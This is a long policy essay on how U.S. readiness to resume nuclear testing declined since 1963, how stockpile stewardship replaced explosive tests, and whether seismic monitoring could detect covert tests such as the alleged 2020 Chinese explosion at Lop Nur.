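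- Engineers would develop new instruments only as far as a prototype. The agencies would order the rest after a decision to test.
- Contractor support fell by about half, to a minimum of key people.
- The joint exercises ended.

By September 1970 the Commission had also disposed of its construction equipment on the atoll and in Hawaii. It had lent most of its buildings at one Hawaiian site to other agencies, including the Post Office, with the right to take them back. Its planners acknowledged that they would have to buy or borrow most of the equipment for a restart. They expected the next version of the programme to allow five to six months for early tests of new devices and about 12 to 14 months for high-altitude tests of Spartan, a long-range missile-defence interceptor. The planned restart time was almost back to that of 1961 and 1962, although the country now had detailed plans, working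 aircraft and an island it could reoccupy.

Officials testified that the effect of the cuts was "primarily in terms of time", and that the time available would do much to determine whether a new test series succeeded.

The official wording took longer to change. In January 1976 President Ford replaced the promise to resume atmospheric tests "promptly" with a promise to maintain "the basic capability" to do so. By then, the stated safeguard had been stricter than the actual programme for more than six years. In 1993 Congress barred the use of any federal money to maintain the ability to test in the atmosphere. According to the Congressional Research Service, the legislators who settled the bill's final text wrote that the country "no longer needs" this capability.

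### Neglect or good sense

In under thirty years, the United States thus went from being ready to resume atmospheric testing within two months to having no such readiness. It may have neglected a duty that had become dull, or it may have stopped funding a safeguard it no longer needed.

The Congressional Research Service's reasons for Ford's decision favour the kinder explanation. Underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important, the public would probably have disliked a return to open-air testing, and staying ready to resume it promptly was expensive. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's history shows how much underground testing had achieved. In the mid-1960s the United States carried out some 40 to 50 underground tests a year. Engineers learned to imitate a nuclear explosion in space by setting off a nuclear device at one end of a long, airless pipe with equipment at the other.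 Radiation travelled down the pipe much as it would through space, and fast-closing gates or the ground shock shut the pipe before debris arrived. The agency also used ordinary explosives to reproduce blast and small reactors to reproduce bursts of neutrons.

It could not reproduce some effects, such as the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a surge of energy that can damage electronics over thousands of square miles. One of the 1962 explosions had affected street lighting in Honolulu from more than 800 miles away, and the treaty prevented further experiments of that kind.

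This gap helps to separate the two explanations. If good sense drove the cuts, they should have fallen mainly on tests that underground work could replace and spared the high-altitude programme. To a fair extent they did. The planners of 1970 gave more weight to high-altitude tests, kept paying for the instruments these needed, and prepared a rocket launch at Johnston Atoll for that September. But the joint exercises ended even though they had served every kind of test, and even the favoured high-altitude tests would take a year or more to begin. Officials blamed a "convergence of technical reasons and budget pressures". Probably the surviving parts of the programme were kept for technical reasons but shrunk to fit the budget.

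The strongest evidence against neglect comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had good reason to complain if their own safeguard failed. *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) records that in July 1977 they told the defense secretary that support for Safeguard C was adequate, while support for underground testing and for the laboratories was only marginally adequate. The lower ratings show that they were evidently willing to criticise. However, their assessment covered July 1975 to September 1976, and for most of that period the standard was Ford's "basic capability", which was much easier to meet.

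The 1977 verdict came in the fifteenth status report on the safeguards, so the Chiefs had been checking roughly once a year. The monitoring office that the Congressional Research Service suggested in 2009 would have done something similar. Regular reports can expose a decline that somebody is trying to hide, but they are less useful when every agency involved has agreed to it.

Readiness was also meant to protect against a sudden Soviet return to atmospheric testing. Underground testing made that danger less serious but did not remove it, because the Soviets could learn from underground tests too and would have gained less by breaking the treaty. The Soviet Union never resumed atmospheric tests, so the longer time the United States would have needed to restart its own did no measurable harm.

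### Underground readiness since 1992

Letting the ability to resume atmospheric testing lapse was arguably sensible because the United States could still test underground. But it stopped underground tests too in September 1992, and since then readiness has meant the ability to set off a nuclear device beneath the Nevada desert. In a 1993 directive, President Clinton set a goal of being able to resume testing within 24 to 36 months. That is still the goal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

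The law does not prevent a return to testing. The act that began the moratorium prohibited underground tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested since then. The president still has the authority to order a test under certain conditions.

The 36-month figure is for a very simple test. Under a memorandum President Biden issued in 2022, the government should be able to explode a weapon from the existing stockpile within that time with "limited diagnostics", meaning few instruments to record what happens inside it. Much of the work in an elaborate test goes into the instruments. In the 1960s, crews ran hundreds of cables, some thousands of feet long, from underground sensors to recorders in trailers on the surface, and the sensors had an instant to send their data before the explosion destroyed them. The Pentagon's tests of how weapons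 and equipment withstood a nuclear explosion took one to two years to prepare and could cost more than $40 million each, at a site with experienced crews and a full schedule. The United States has not tested since 1992 and could hardly expect to prepare such a test faster.

A test with few instruments could show whether a warhead works, but it would be much less help in finding out why one had failed or whether a repair had fixed the fault. Yet Clinton's Safeguard F provided for a return to testing in case officials lost confidence in a warhead. The 36-month test is more useful for responding to a rival's nuclear test than for fixing a defective weapon.

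Biden's memorandum also makes the large assumption that the existing legal and regulatory barriers will already have been overcome. A 2012 National Academies study found that environmental, health and safety rules would determine the restart time more than the technical work or equipment repairs would. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which now runs the weapons programme, agrees that full compliance would lengthen the wait. The president can declare a national emergency and waive the rules, so the official restart time depends partly on an unpredictable political decision.

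Those rules deal with a real hazard. In April 1966, radioactive gas began escaping through a crack in the ground in Nevada a minute after an underground test called Pin Stripe. Aircraft found the cloud about 300 miles to the east the next day, and health officials had a dairy in the town of Hiko put 134 cows on dry feed. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, nobody received a dose above the official limit. This happened to crews who were testing all the time, whereas a president who waived the rules today would depend on people who had not contained a nuclear explosion for more than thirty years, if they ever had. A leak that carried debris beyond the country's borders would also break the 1963 treaty.

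The National Nuclear Security Administration has not funded test readiness as a separate programme since fiscal year 2010. It pays for the work through broader accounts, mainly the one for stockpile research, technology and engineering, for which it requested $4.2 billion in fiscal 2026, up $1.1 billion from the year before. This arrangement may protect readiness, because Congress is more likely to support a large research programme than a test site on stand-by. But Congress can no longer see from the budget how much is spent on readiness, and the drilling and sealing skills that only a full test requires could disappear while total funding keeps growing.

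### A yearly practice test

Barry Hannah, the former Navy warhead official who proposed an annual rehearsal in 2009, was worried about those skills. He told the Congressional Research Service that many lessons of the testing years "are not being retained". In his rehearsal, crews would prepare a shaft, build instruments and a dummy device, lower everything into the ground and seal the shaft as though for a real explosion. That would keep the skills in use and show which equipment the country still needed. Hannah expected there would be little time to prepare if a test ever became necessary.

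His proposal would restore something like the joint exercises that ended in 1969. It would also provide evidence about the restart time, which so far has only been estimated. If a crew took eighteen months to lower a dummy device, that would cast doubt on the official figure. The exercise could not show how long the legal work would take, or whether the laboratories could prepare and instrument a live warhead. Other governments might also mistake the rehearsal for preparations to test.

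The National Nuclear Security Administration relies instead on its continuing work at the laboratories and the Nevada site, especially subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. These experiments keep scientists working and instruments in use, but they do not require anyone to prepare and seal a shaft to contain a full nuclear explosion.

### The order of October 2025

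On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would begin immediately. A president finally seemed to be calling on the capability that Safeguard C was supposed to preserve.

It was unclear which activities of other countries the United States would match. Britain and France, like the United States, observe a "zero-yield" standard, which rules out even a very small nuclear explosion. American officials say Russia has exceeded it in some experiments. They also say China is too secretive to judge, and have accused it of an explosive test in 2020. Matching Russia might therefore mean tiny nuclear releases, which are a different undertaking from a full explosion in a deep shaft. On 2 November the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion were not nuclear explosions.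 On 16 December, after further statements by Trump, the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether or how policy would change.

The order had not changed the stated posture either. The August edition of the same Congressional Research Service report had given a restart time of 24 to 36 months, and the December edition repeated it. If preparations had begun on the day of Trump's announcement, a simple test would have been due between October 2027 and October 2028. His term ends in January 2029, so if preparations had taken the full 36 months, he would have had less than three months left to test, and a successor could have cancelled a test that ran late. With a restart time this long, a president who begins preparations cannot be sure of finishing them, which weakens readiness as a warning to rivals.

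Some of Trump's former officials had wanted to change this. One argued that the government should "move to immediate test readiness" so that a president could respond flexibly to what rivals did. This was close to the original Safeguard C, because it called for the ability to test quickly and not necessarily for a test. Another argued in 2024 for testing new weapons, to stay ahead of the Russian and Chinese stockpiles combined. When officials in Trump's first administration discussed a test in 2020, some advocates thought it might help bring Russia and China into arms control talks.

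Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied in November 2025 that Russia and China would gain most if the United States resumed nuclear testing. The United States has carried out 1,054 tests by its own count, far more than either of them, and has much better computers for interpreting the results, so a general return to testing would let them catch up. President Putin had already said in October that Russia would respond in kind if others tested.

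Even if Hecker is right that the United States would lose by testing first, it still has an interest in being able to answer another country's test. For that purpose, the important measure is its restart time compared with its rivals'. The Pentagon has reported that China may be preparing to operate its test site at Lop Nur all year. A country that can choose when to resume testing, as the Soviet Union did in 1961, would have a long head start on one that needs two to three years to prepare.

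### How far Power was right

Power's doubt is best supported for the parts of the safeguard that cost money each year. The exercises lasted until 1969, and the dedicated funding for underground readiness ended after fiscal 2009. The government did not openly abandon its promise in either case. Because nobody had defined "promptly", letting the programme's readiness time slip from two months to more than a year did not clearly break the promise, and Ford could later lower the standard without the Senate's consent.

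The official restart time for underground tests is evidence against Power, because it has survived for more than three decades under presidents of both parties, although it rests only on presidential policy. But a government can keep an official target without being able to meet it. Nobody has tested whether the government can restart within this time, and by 2022 the target applied only to a simple test for which someone else had already removed the legal obstacles.

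A slow restart is also less alarming if the country is unlikely to need a test. Atmospheric readiness declined while underground tests were providing most of the same information, so its decline is weak evidence that safeguards fade through inattention. A similar defence of the decline in underground readiness is that stockpile stewardship can replace test explosions. If so, accepting a delay of two to three years may be a reasonable way to save money. Otherwise, the country would face that delay just after discovering that it could not trust its warheads.

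## Whether weapons expertise survived without explosions

A wait of two to three years for a nuclear test matters less if scientists can vouch for the warheads without one. They have had to do so since 1992, when the moratorium ended the explosions that the first safeguard had called for. In 1993 Congress created the stockpile stewardship programme to preserve "the core intellectual and technical competencies of the United States in nuclear weapons", as the Congressional Research Service records. Clinton then made the programme his Safeguard A and kept the earlier promise of modern laboratories and good scientists as Safeguard B. The two became hard to tell apart, because stewardship is the work those laboratories and scientists do.

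### What took the place of testing

Ending nuclear tests changed weapons work less than it might seem, according to George Miller, a former director of the Livermore laboratory who designed weapons in the testing years. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025), he argues that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests". There were too few tests to cover all the conditions a weapon might meet, and crews always had to alter the weapon somewhat to test it. Each test also revealed little, because a weapon's materials block most information about its interior from the instruments outside. Designers could infer the size of the explosion but needed calculations to explain it, and then they gave their judgment. Stewardship still ends in a judgment, but most of the new evidence comes from sources other than nuclear tests.

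The work begins with surveillance, in which technicians examine warheads from the stockpile for aged parts and measure changes in properties such as a material's strength or crystal structure. They can test some aged parts directly, including the conventional explosives that start a nuclear detonation. For others, they compare old samples with new ones. A possible fault leads to an investigation, and in 2009 a congressional commission urged the country's leaders to use these investigations to track the health of the stockpile. In 2001, General Shalikashvili had worried that more prominent parts of the programme might displace surveillance.

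A warhead's first stage works by implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core, called a pit, until it sustains a chain reaction. Los Alamos takes detailed X-ray pictures of imploding pits, but with another material in place of the plutonium. To study how plutonium itself behaves, the laboratories rely on subcritical experiments, in which the plutonium cannot form a critical mass. *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), an article in a Los Alamos magazine, describes how crews run these experiments nearly 1,000 feet beneath the Nevada desert. They put plutonium and explosives in a steel vessel, and the explosives crush the plutonium while an X-ray machine called Cygnus records how its shape and density change.

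By October 2025 the laboratories had carried out more than 30 of these experiments, roughly one a year, which is a small fraction of the pace of underground testing in the 1960s. The National Nuclear Security Administration reported one on 14 May 2024 (NNSA 2024). Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to begin a series of five in early 2026, and the test director had been preparing for them since 2018. Four of the five need ZEUS, a machine still under construction that will send neutrons through the plutonium and measure how close it comes to a chain reaction. Another machine, Scorpius, should be ready in the early 2030s to photograph the last part of an implosion, which scientists still do not fully understand. The weapons programme identified that gap in 2014, so filling it will have taken more than fifteen years.

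Later in a nuclear explosion, temperatures and pressures rise far beyond what ordinary explosives can produce. Livermore studies these conditions at the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that compresses and heats a capsule of fusion fuel. It first ignited the fuel in December 2022. The NNSA's administrator reports in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (Williams, 2026) that a shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy. That is about the energy of two kilograms of TNT. A one-kiloton bomb releases roughly half a million times as much, so designers need calculations to apply results from the laser to a weapon.

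The laboratories therefore feed these results into computer simulations, and check the simulations against the country's pre-1992 tests. In the testing years, designers adjusted their simulations to match one test at a time, and often needed different adjustments for two tests of the same family of designs. Miller says a simulation can now match all the tests of a broad category of warhead, often without much adjustment. The computers, he says, are about ten million times as powerful as those of thirty years ago. He acknowledges that no single approach yet reproduces every test.

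From the 1960s, simulations of past tests appeared to violate conservation of energy because some of the energy was missing. Designers could tolerate this while they could still explode a device to see that it worked. After 1992 they could no longer test, and stewardship scientists eventually solved the problem with better theory, simulations and experiments. Joseph Martz, a Los Alamos engineer who began his career in the testing years, calls testing "the world's biggest shortcut" because it let people build weapons without understanding every detail.

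The final step is to compare the margin with the uncertainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warhead's first stage must produce 100 units of energy to set off the second, and simulations predict 130, a margin of 30. If the prediction could be wrong by 10, the warhead passes comfortably, but if it could be wrong by 40, the warhead may not work. Ageing can reduce the margin, and refurbishment can restore it. The method depends on a realistic estimate of the uncertainty, which designers misjudged during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, by Foster's account.

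### Making Fogbank again

Refurbishment needs factories as well as laboratories, and the W76 warhead shows what can happen when a factory stops making something. The W76, which sits on submarine-launched Trident missiles, entered service in 1978 and was the most numerous warhead in the American stockpile in 2009. It contains a classified material code-named Fogbank. When engineers set out to extend the warhead's life, they found that they could not make Fogbank. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee had tried for several years to duplicate the material.

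The Government Accountability Office (GAO) explained the trouble in March 2009. The weapons programme had kept few records when it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and nearly everyone who knew the process had since retired or moved to other work, according to a passage quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*. The refurbishment started more than a year late, and the Fogbank problem added $69 million to its cost.

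Some press coverage took this as proof that expertise was being lost. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, replied that the cause was terrible management. GAO (2009) did find that officials had failed to manage cost, schedule and technical risks effectively. But the risk they had mismanaged was that hardly anyone still knew how to make the material, so both sides were describing much the same failure. An NNSA spokesman said the agency had not lost its crucial skills, which is hard to reconcile with what the auditors wrote about Fogbank.

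Engineers searched old records and eventually restored the process. Barry Hannah, who chaired the group in charge of the refurbishment, told the Congressional Research Service that where they did not fully understand how their predecessors had made something, they copied the original process as exactly as possible. They may therefore have recovered the process without learning why it worked. They also improved the system that supplies boost gas, which strengthens the first stage through fusion, to give the warhead more margin in case the new parts behaved differently from the old. Hannah, who had helped to run the programme, called it excellent in technology, schedule and cost in the same year that GAO criticised its handling of all three.

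The moratorium probably made this loss more expensive, but it did not cause it, since a test ban does not stop anyone from making Fogbank. Before the moratorium, engineers could have tried an easier substitute and set off a device to see whether it worked. Without tests, the safest course was to reproduce the original.

The safeguards did not protect the material either. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs asked for laboratories, scientists and tests. Many of the warhead factories were then no more than ten years old, and all of them were busy, so presumably nobody thought they needed a safeguard. Clinton's list of safeguards also left them out.

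### The yearly assessment

Every year, the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia must assess the warheads in their charge and state whether they still trust them. The commander of Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, must do the same. Design teams present their findings to their director, who also hears from a team at the rival design laboratory that has done its own calculations and from an internal "red team" that looks for faults. At Sandia, three independent teams check the work, according to Sandia Lab News (2025). A separate panel of experts advises the commander.

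Under the U.S. Code, these four officials must report by 1 December to the relevant cabinet secretary and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which represents the military and the Energy Department. Each must say whether an underground test is necessary to resolve a problem and, if so, specify the test and explain why the alternatives fall short. The secretaries of energy and defense then report to the president. In March, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*, he sends Congress their reports, the officials' letters and any comments of his own.

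A laboratory director who disagrees with the other directors can state the disagreement in a letter that reaches both the president and Congress. A designer who disagrees with the director has a less certain route, because the teams that the law provides to challenge each laboratory's assessment submit their findings to the head of that same laboratory. The 1999 safeguards amendment would have required the secretaries to forward minority views, but it lapsed with the treaty.

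That amendment would also have tied a failed certification to the treaty's withdrawal clause. The United States would have declared in advance that high confidence in its warheads affected its "supreme interests", and that any event casting doubt on them would be grounds for withdrawal. If the secretaries could not certify the stockpile, they would have advised the president on whether to test, and he would have had to withdraw from the treaty before testing. The declaration would have made it harder for officials to argue later that a faulty warhead was too minor to justify withdrawal.

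None of this is binding today. The United States had still not ratified the treaty by September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). A president who received a bad assessment could order an underground test without withdrawing from any treaty.

No president is known to have needed a nuclear test. The two secretaries had given 13 favourable assessments by March 2009, and at one a year the total would now be about 30. Mark Schneider, an advocate of renewed testing whom Miller quotes at length, calls the process "a quasi-political exercise" and believes that the laboratories have developed vested interests. Miller, who took part as a director, remembers intense reviews by people who knew as much as the designers.

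Thirty favourable assessments cannot settle this argument, because timid assessors would give them even if the warheads had problems. Outsiders would learn more from a case in which a red team had overruled a design team, or a director had come close to asking for a test, but they are unlikely to see one because much of the evidence behind today's assessments is secret. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, several of the early letters were unclassified and only a few pages long, and their writers had recent experience of testing.

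### Money, staff and factories

Congress has kept paying for stewardship, at least as measured by the total budget. It appropriated $68.9 billion for fiscal 1996 to 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year. For fiscal 2027 Williams has requested $27.4 billion under the same budget heading, roughly five times as much before adjusting for inflation. The heading covers factories, security and transport as well as science. Research and engineering would receive $4.6 billion, including $1.5 billion for the programme that runs subcritical experiments, $914 million for laser fusion and $910 million for computing.

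Parts of the programme were still underfunded. By 2009 a physicist who advised Los Alamos and Livermore had complained that lack of money had "crippled" two projects on boosting, a process that every modern American warhead depends on. Miller, then Livermore's director, said that reduced funding was eroding the lab's ability to improve the physics in its simulations. In 2025 he called stewardship "phenomenally successful", so either the shortage did less harm than he had feared or later budgets made up for it.

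Funding can do little to stop designers with test experience from growing old. A designer who was 30 at the time of the last test turned 64 in 2026. Robert Gates, the defense secretary under Bush and Obama, spoke of a "serious brain drain" as veteran designers and technicians left. Miller replies that the laser attracts talented people, that working on it trains them to question their assumptions, and that today's stewards understand the weapons better than his own generation did. But he also writes that the skills needed to make major changes to a warhead have atrophied. Recruitment is still difficult. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against the laboratory's weapons work, reported that speakers at an industry conference in 2026 described the workforce as the greatest barrier to their plans.

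The factories deteriorated most. By 2008 the steam plant at Oak Ridge had been running continuously since 1954, and its failure could have stopped weapons work there. Williams told Congress in April 2026 that the site still processed uranium in a building from the wartime Manhattan Project. He said decades of underinvestment had led to "the degradation and loss of critical capabilities", and asked for $8.8 billion to modernise production. The replacements have problems too. In February 2026, GAO auditors found that eight of 12 projects in the definition phase were on hold, being redesigned, facing design problems or being assessed for effects on cost and schedule, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

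The laboratories that the safeguards named are in better condition than the factories they left out. GAO reported in 2026 that a 2022 NNSA review had described many of the agency's science facilities as relatively new and well maintained, although decades old. The safeguards may not be the reason for the difference. After the Cold War, the country needed its scientists more than before but had little use for factories that could produce thousands of warheads.

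### What only a test could show

Schneider compares stewardship to putting a new aircraft into service without ever flying it. Miller answers that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time, and that a refurbished warhead is no more new than a reconditioned Chevrolet from the 1980s. He also points out that the United States never tested any weapon often enough to measure its reliability. A government would need 59 successful tests in a row of one type of warhead to be 95 per cent confident that the type works at least 95 per cent of the time.

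But that calculation covers only random faults, which affect individual warheads. A single test could reveal a fault shared by every warhead of a type. For example, if the new Fogbank behaved differently from the old in the heat of an explosion, all the refurbished W76s might fail. Laboratory experiments can check parts of the process separately, and simulations can combine the results, but only a nuclear explosion tests the whole sequence at once. Even a successful test would mainly show that the warhead worked under that day's conditions, not how close it came to failing.

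Very small explosions would add less. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, the United States ran experiments with nuclear yields equivalent to no more than four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. Miller considers such tests far too expensive for the information they provide. So if the United States ran tests as tiny as those it attributes to Russia, it would learn little about whether its own warheads work.

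Miller agrees that overconfidence is the main risk at the laboratories. He doubts that a few demonstration tests would cure it, because they would probably succeed and make people even more confident. Designers learned humility from a large programme of difficult new designs, some of which failed. Resuming such a programme would be expensive. Testing cost $548 million in 1985, or about $1.65 billion in today's money, and Miller expects that it would actually cost much more now. The money would probably come from the experiments and simulations that the yearly assessments depend on.

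His opinion carries some weight because he has changed it. In March 1992 he told a House panel that it would be "imprudent" to accept further limits on testing until the laboratories had found other ways to keep weapons reliable and prevent the loss of expertise. He now thinks they have. He is hardly neutral, since he helped develop the stewardship programme and oversaw construction of its laser, but he also wants a compulsory outside review with access to all the classified data. The last comparable study dates from 1999, and its panel included Foster and James Schlesinger, who had both just argued against the test ban. A new panel could find out whether the laboratories' estimates of their own uncertainty withstand hostile questioning, though it could not replace a test either.

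### The move to new warheads

The military has accepted the laboratories' judgment. In March 2026 the head of US nuclear forces supported the most recent certification and saw no need for warhead tests, according to Air Force Times' *Commander heading US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests*. The same week Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that the administration was still deciding how to carry out President Trump's order to test "on an equal basis", and he did not rule out full underground explosions. If the United States tests in the next few years, rivalry with Russia and China is a more likely reason than a failed assessment.

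The weapons programme's own plans may pose a harder challenge for stewardship. Miller's case for doing without explosions holds only while changes stay close to designs that the old tests covered. Shalikashvili warned in 2001 that even small modifications could add up until nobody could certify a warhead without a test. For thirty years the programme mostly refurbished old designs, but Williams told Congress that the NNSA "will no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on production. It plans to start making a new warhead, the W93, in the mid-2030s. A separate team intends to demonstrate novel weapons within two years and have them ready for the military two years after that.

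Miller expects the new designs to differ from tested ones only in some details, and to be sturdier and easier to make. The Los Alamos Study Group writes that both design laboratories have begun to use artificial intelligence throughout their work and report a twentyfold increase in the speed of warhead design calculations. But designers will still have only the tests from before 1992 to check those calculations against, and those tests become less informative as new warheads depart further from the old ones.

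## Whether monitoring could catch cheating in time

Laboratories and test sites help a state respond to a rival that breaks a test ban, but only after someone detects the violation. The Joint Chiefs addressed this in Safeguard D, which promised better monitoring. That promise came under scrutiny in February 2026, when the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test almost six years earlier.

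### Sensors and intelligence

Different kinds of test need different sensors. Aircraft can collect radioactive debris from a test in the atmosphere. To detect tests in space, the United States launched its first Vela satellites in October 1963, a week after the treaty entered into force. Underground tests remained legal, but Washington still wanted to detect them, mainly with seismometers. The Air Force Technical Applications Center is central to detecting tests. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* calls it "the intelligence entity that looks for nuclear explosions". According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress funds detection partly through the Energy Department and partly through classified sums for the centre. The Global Seismic Network, an open system of 152 stations, also contributes data.

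Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing compressional waves with shear waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, which usually produces more shear waves. The comparison becomes less reliable as the signal gets weaker and fewer stations record it.

Clinton took the split between explosion monitoring (D) and wider intelligence (E) from the Senate, which had introduced it in 1990 for the two treaties that limited the size of underground tests. The split made sense because a seismometer may detect an explosion but cannot show what the other side learned from it or plans to build.

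The rewording also changed what Safeguard D required, from better monitoring in 1963 to research on improving monitoring in 1990, so a government could meet the 1990 requirement by running good experiments while its working monitoring network aged.

### How much cheating a state can afford to miss

The Chiefs had judged monitoring by whether successful cheating would seriously harm the balance of power. The Congressional Research Service described the aim similarly in 2009, as detecting secret tests "that could be militarily significant". Monitoring meets this standard if tests too small to detect would not be militarily significant.

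To apply the standard, a government has to know what a rival could gain from tests of each size. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, summarises estimates from a 2012 National Academies study:

- An experiment that barely starts a self-sustaining chain reaction can help with safety, with some problems in design software, and with a few simple fission weapons.
- Explosions below 100 tonnes of TNT equivalent can also help to develop low-yield weapons that do without boosting.
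- Explosions of between 100 and 1,000 tonnes can help to improve implosion designs and to prove that a compact weapon works.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide monitoring network from Vienna, although the treaty is not in force. On 6 February 2026, it put the network's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent (CTBTO, 2026). A state could therefore carry out some useful tests below the threshold, even without muffling them.

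Monitors can detect smaller explosions near old test sites than the global figure suggests. Seismologists can pick out a faint signal that would otherwise be lost in the noise by comparing it with the recorded waves of an earlier explosion at almost the same spot. Liang quotes two experts from the Livermore laboratory who wrote in 2020 that this may lower the threshold to a few tonnes or less. A cheat could avoid the comparison by moving to a new site, but would then have to hide the digging from satellites.

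Monitors have a better chance of catching a rival that tests repeatedly, as it may need to do to develop a new weapon. If a rival carried out six tests, with an independent 70 per cent chance of hiding each, it would have only about a 12 per cent chance of hiding all of them. But the chances are probably not independent, since a cavity that hides one explosion well may hide the next one too.

The value of a test also depends on who carries it out. China has acknowledged only 45 tests, so it has more to learn from each new one than the Soviet Union did, which had tested a great deal. A threshold that was adequate against the Soviet Union might therefore be too high against China.

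### How a cavity muffles an explosion

In an ordinary underground test, the device sits close to the rock, which carries much of the shock to distant sensors. Decoupling means setting off the device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. Both the United States and the Soviet Union tried this. The strongest decoupling on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller than it was. The National Academies study estimated a factor of only 20 to 40 in harder rock.

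With a detection threshold of 500 tonnes, those factors would in theory let a state hide an explosion of 10 to 20 kilotons in rock, but the digging required makes that much harder in practice. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that hiding about one kiloton takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means removing about 33,500 cubic metres of material. If the volume must grow in proportion to the yield, ten kilotons would need a cavity 43 metres in radius, and the state would have to dig out and dispose of ten times as much material.

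Kitov notes that radioactive gas can also seep through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that no seismometer recorded, though thick salt can seal the gas in. A cheating state can't be sure beforehand how well the cavity will muffle the explosion, so if it fears exposure, it would have to assume the cavity will work poorly and set off a smaller explosion.

### The signal from Kazakhstan

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno of the State Department told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out "one such yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020, as TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* reported. He said China had used decoupling to hide it and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. Some later accounts confused that figure with the size of the 2020 event.

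Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away, at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He declined to give its size or to say whether the government had other intelligence.

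The station, PS23, belongs to the CTBTO's network, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the organisation's data might persuade other countries better than American data and would let Washington keep its classified systems out of the argument. PS23 also has the advantage of being in Kazakhstan, where China could not block the CTBTO's access to it. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a commentary from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), reports that in 2020 the State Department complained that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to seismic sensors on Chinese territory.

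NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found the same signal. The signal's compressional waves were strong relative to its shear waves, as in an explosion, but a small earthquake can look like that too, especially in data from a single station. Ben Dando, who heads the foundation's seismology work, told Brumfiel that he could neither confirm nor deny a test.

The estimated yield depends on whether the explosion was decoupled, meaning set off in a cavity. Dando thought a magnitude of 2.75 would mean perhaps tens of tonnes if the explosion was in close contact with the rock, and hundreds of tonnes or even a kiloton if it was decoupled. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that NORSAR's analysis gave a lower figure of 3 to 15 tonnes before any allowance for decoupling. Multiplying that range by the decoupling factors for hard rock gives 60 to 600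 tonnes, and multiplying it by the record factor for salt gives about 200 to 1,050 tonnes.

Analysts disagree about which factor applies. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, write that the site lies in a salt lake and suits decoupling, while Liang says China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock. So the same signal could come from a safety test of little military importance, a useful step towards a compact warhead, or no nuclear test at all.

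### What outsiders could and could not establish

The CTBTO said in its first statement, on the day of the accusation, that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test and that later analysis had not changed that finding. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said that this "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026) also quotes him as calling the accusation a pretext for American testing.

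But a network with a threshold of 500 tonnes could not show that. On 17 February CTBTO (2026) reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart and far below the threshold, whose cause it could not assess with confidence from its data alone. Osugi finds it unclear why the organisation did not mention them at first. The two statements are compatible, because a tremor too weak to classify is not an event "consistent with" a nuclear test, but the earlier one gave China a much stronger argument than the evidence supported. In October 2025, CTBTO (2025) had claimed that the system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". By April 2026 the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said it was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

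The two events are also hard to reconcile with Yeaw's account of a single explosion. Either an underground explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity or ordinary earthquakes can produce a pair of tremors, according to an article reposted in Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?*. The CTBTO's coordinates put the events nearly 60 kilometres apart and, by Osugi's reckoning, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. If the coordinates are accurate, the events could not have been an explosion and a collapse in the same cavity. But NORSAR warns that one station cannot fix a location precisely, so the distances are weak evidence that China did not conduct a test.

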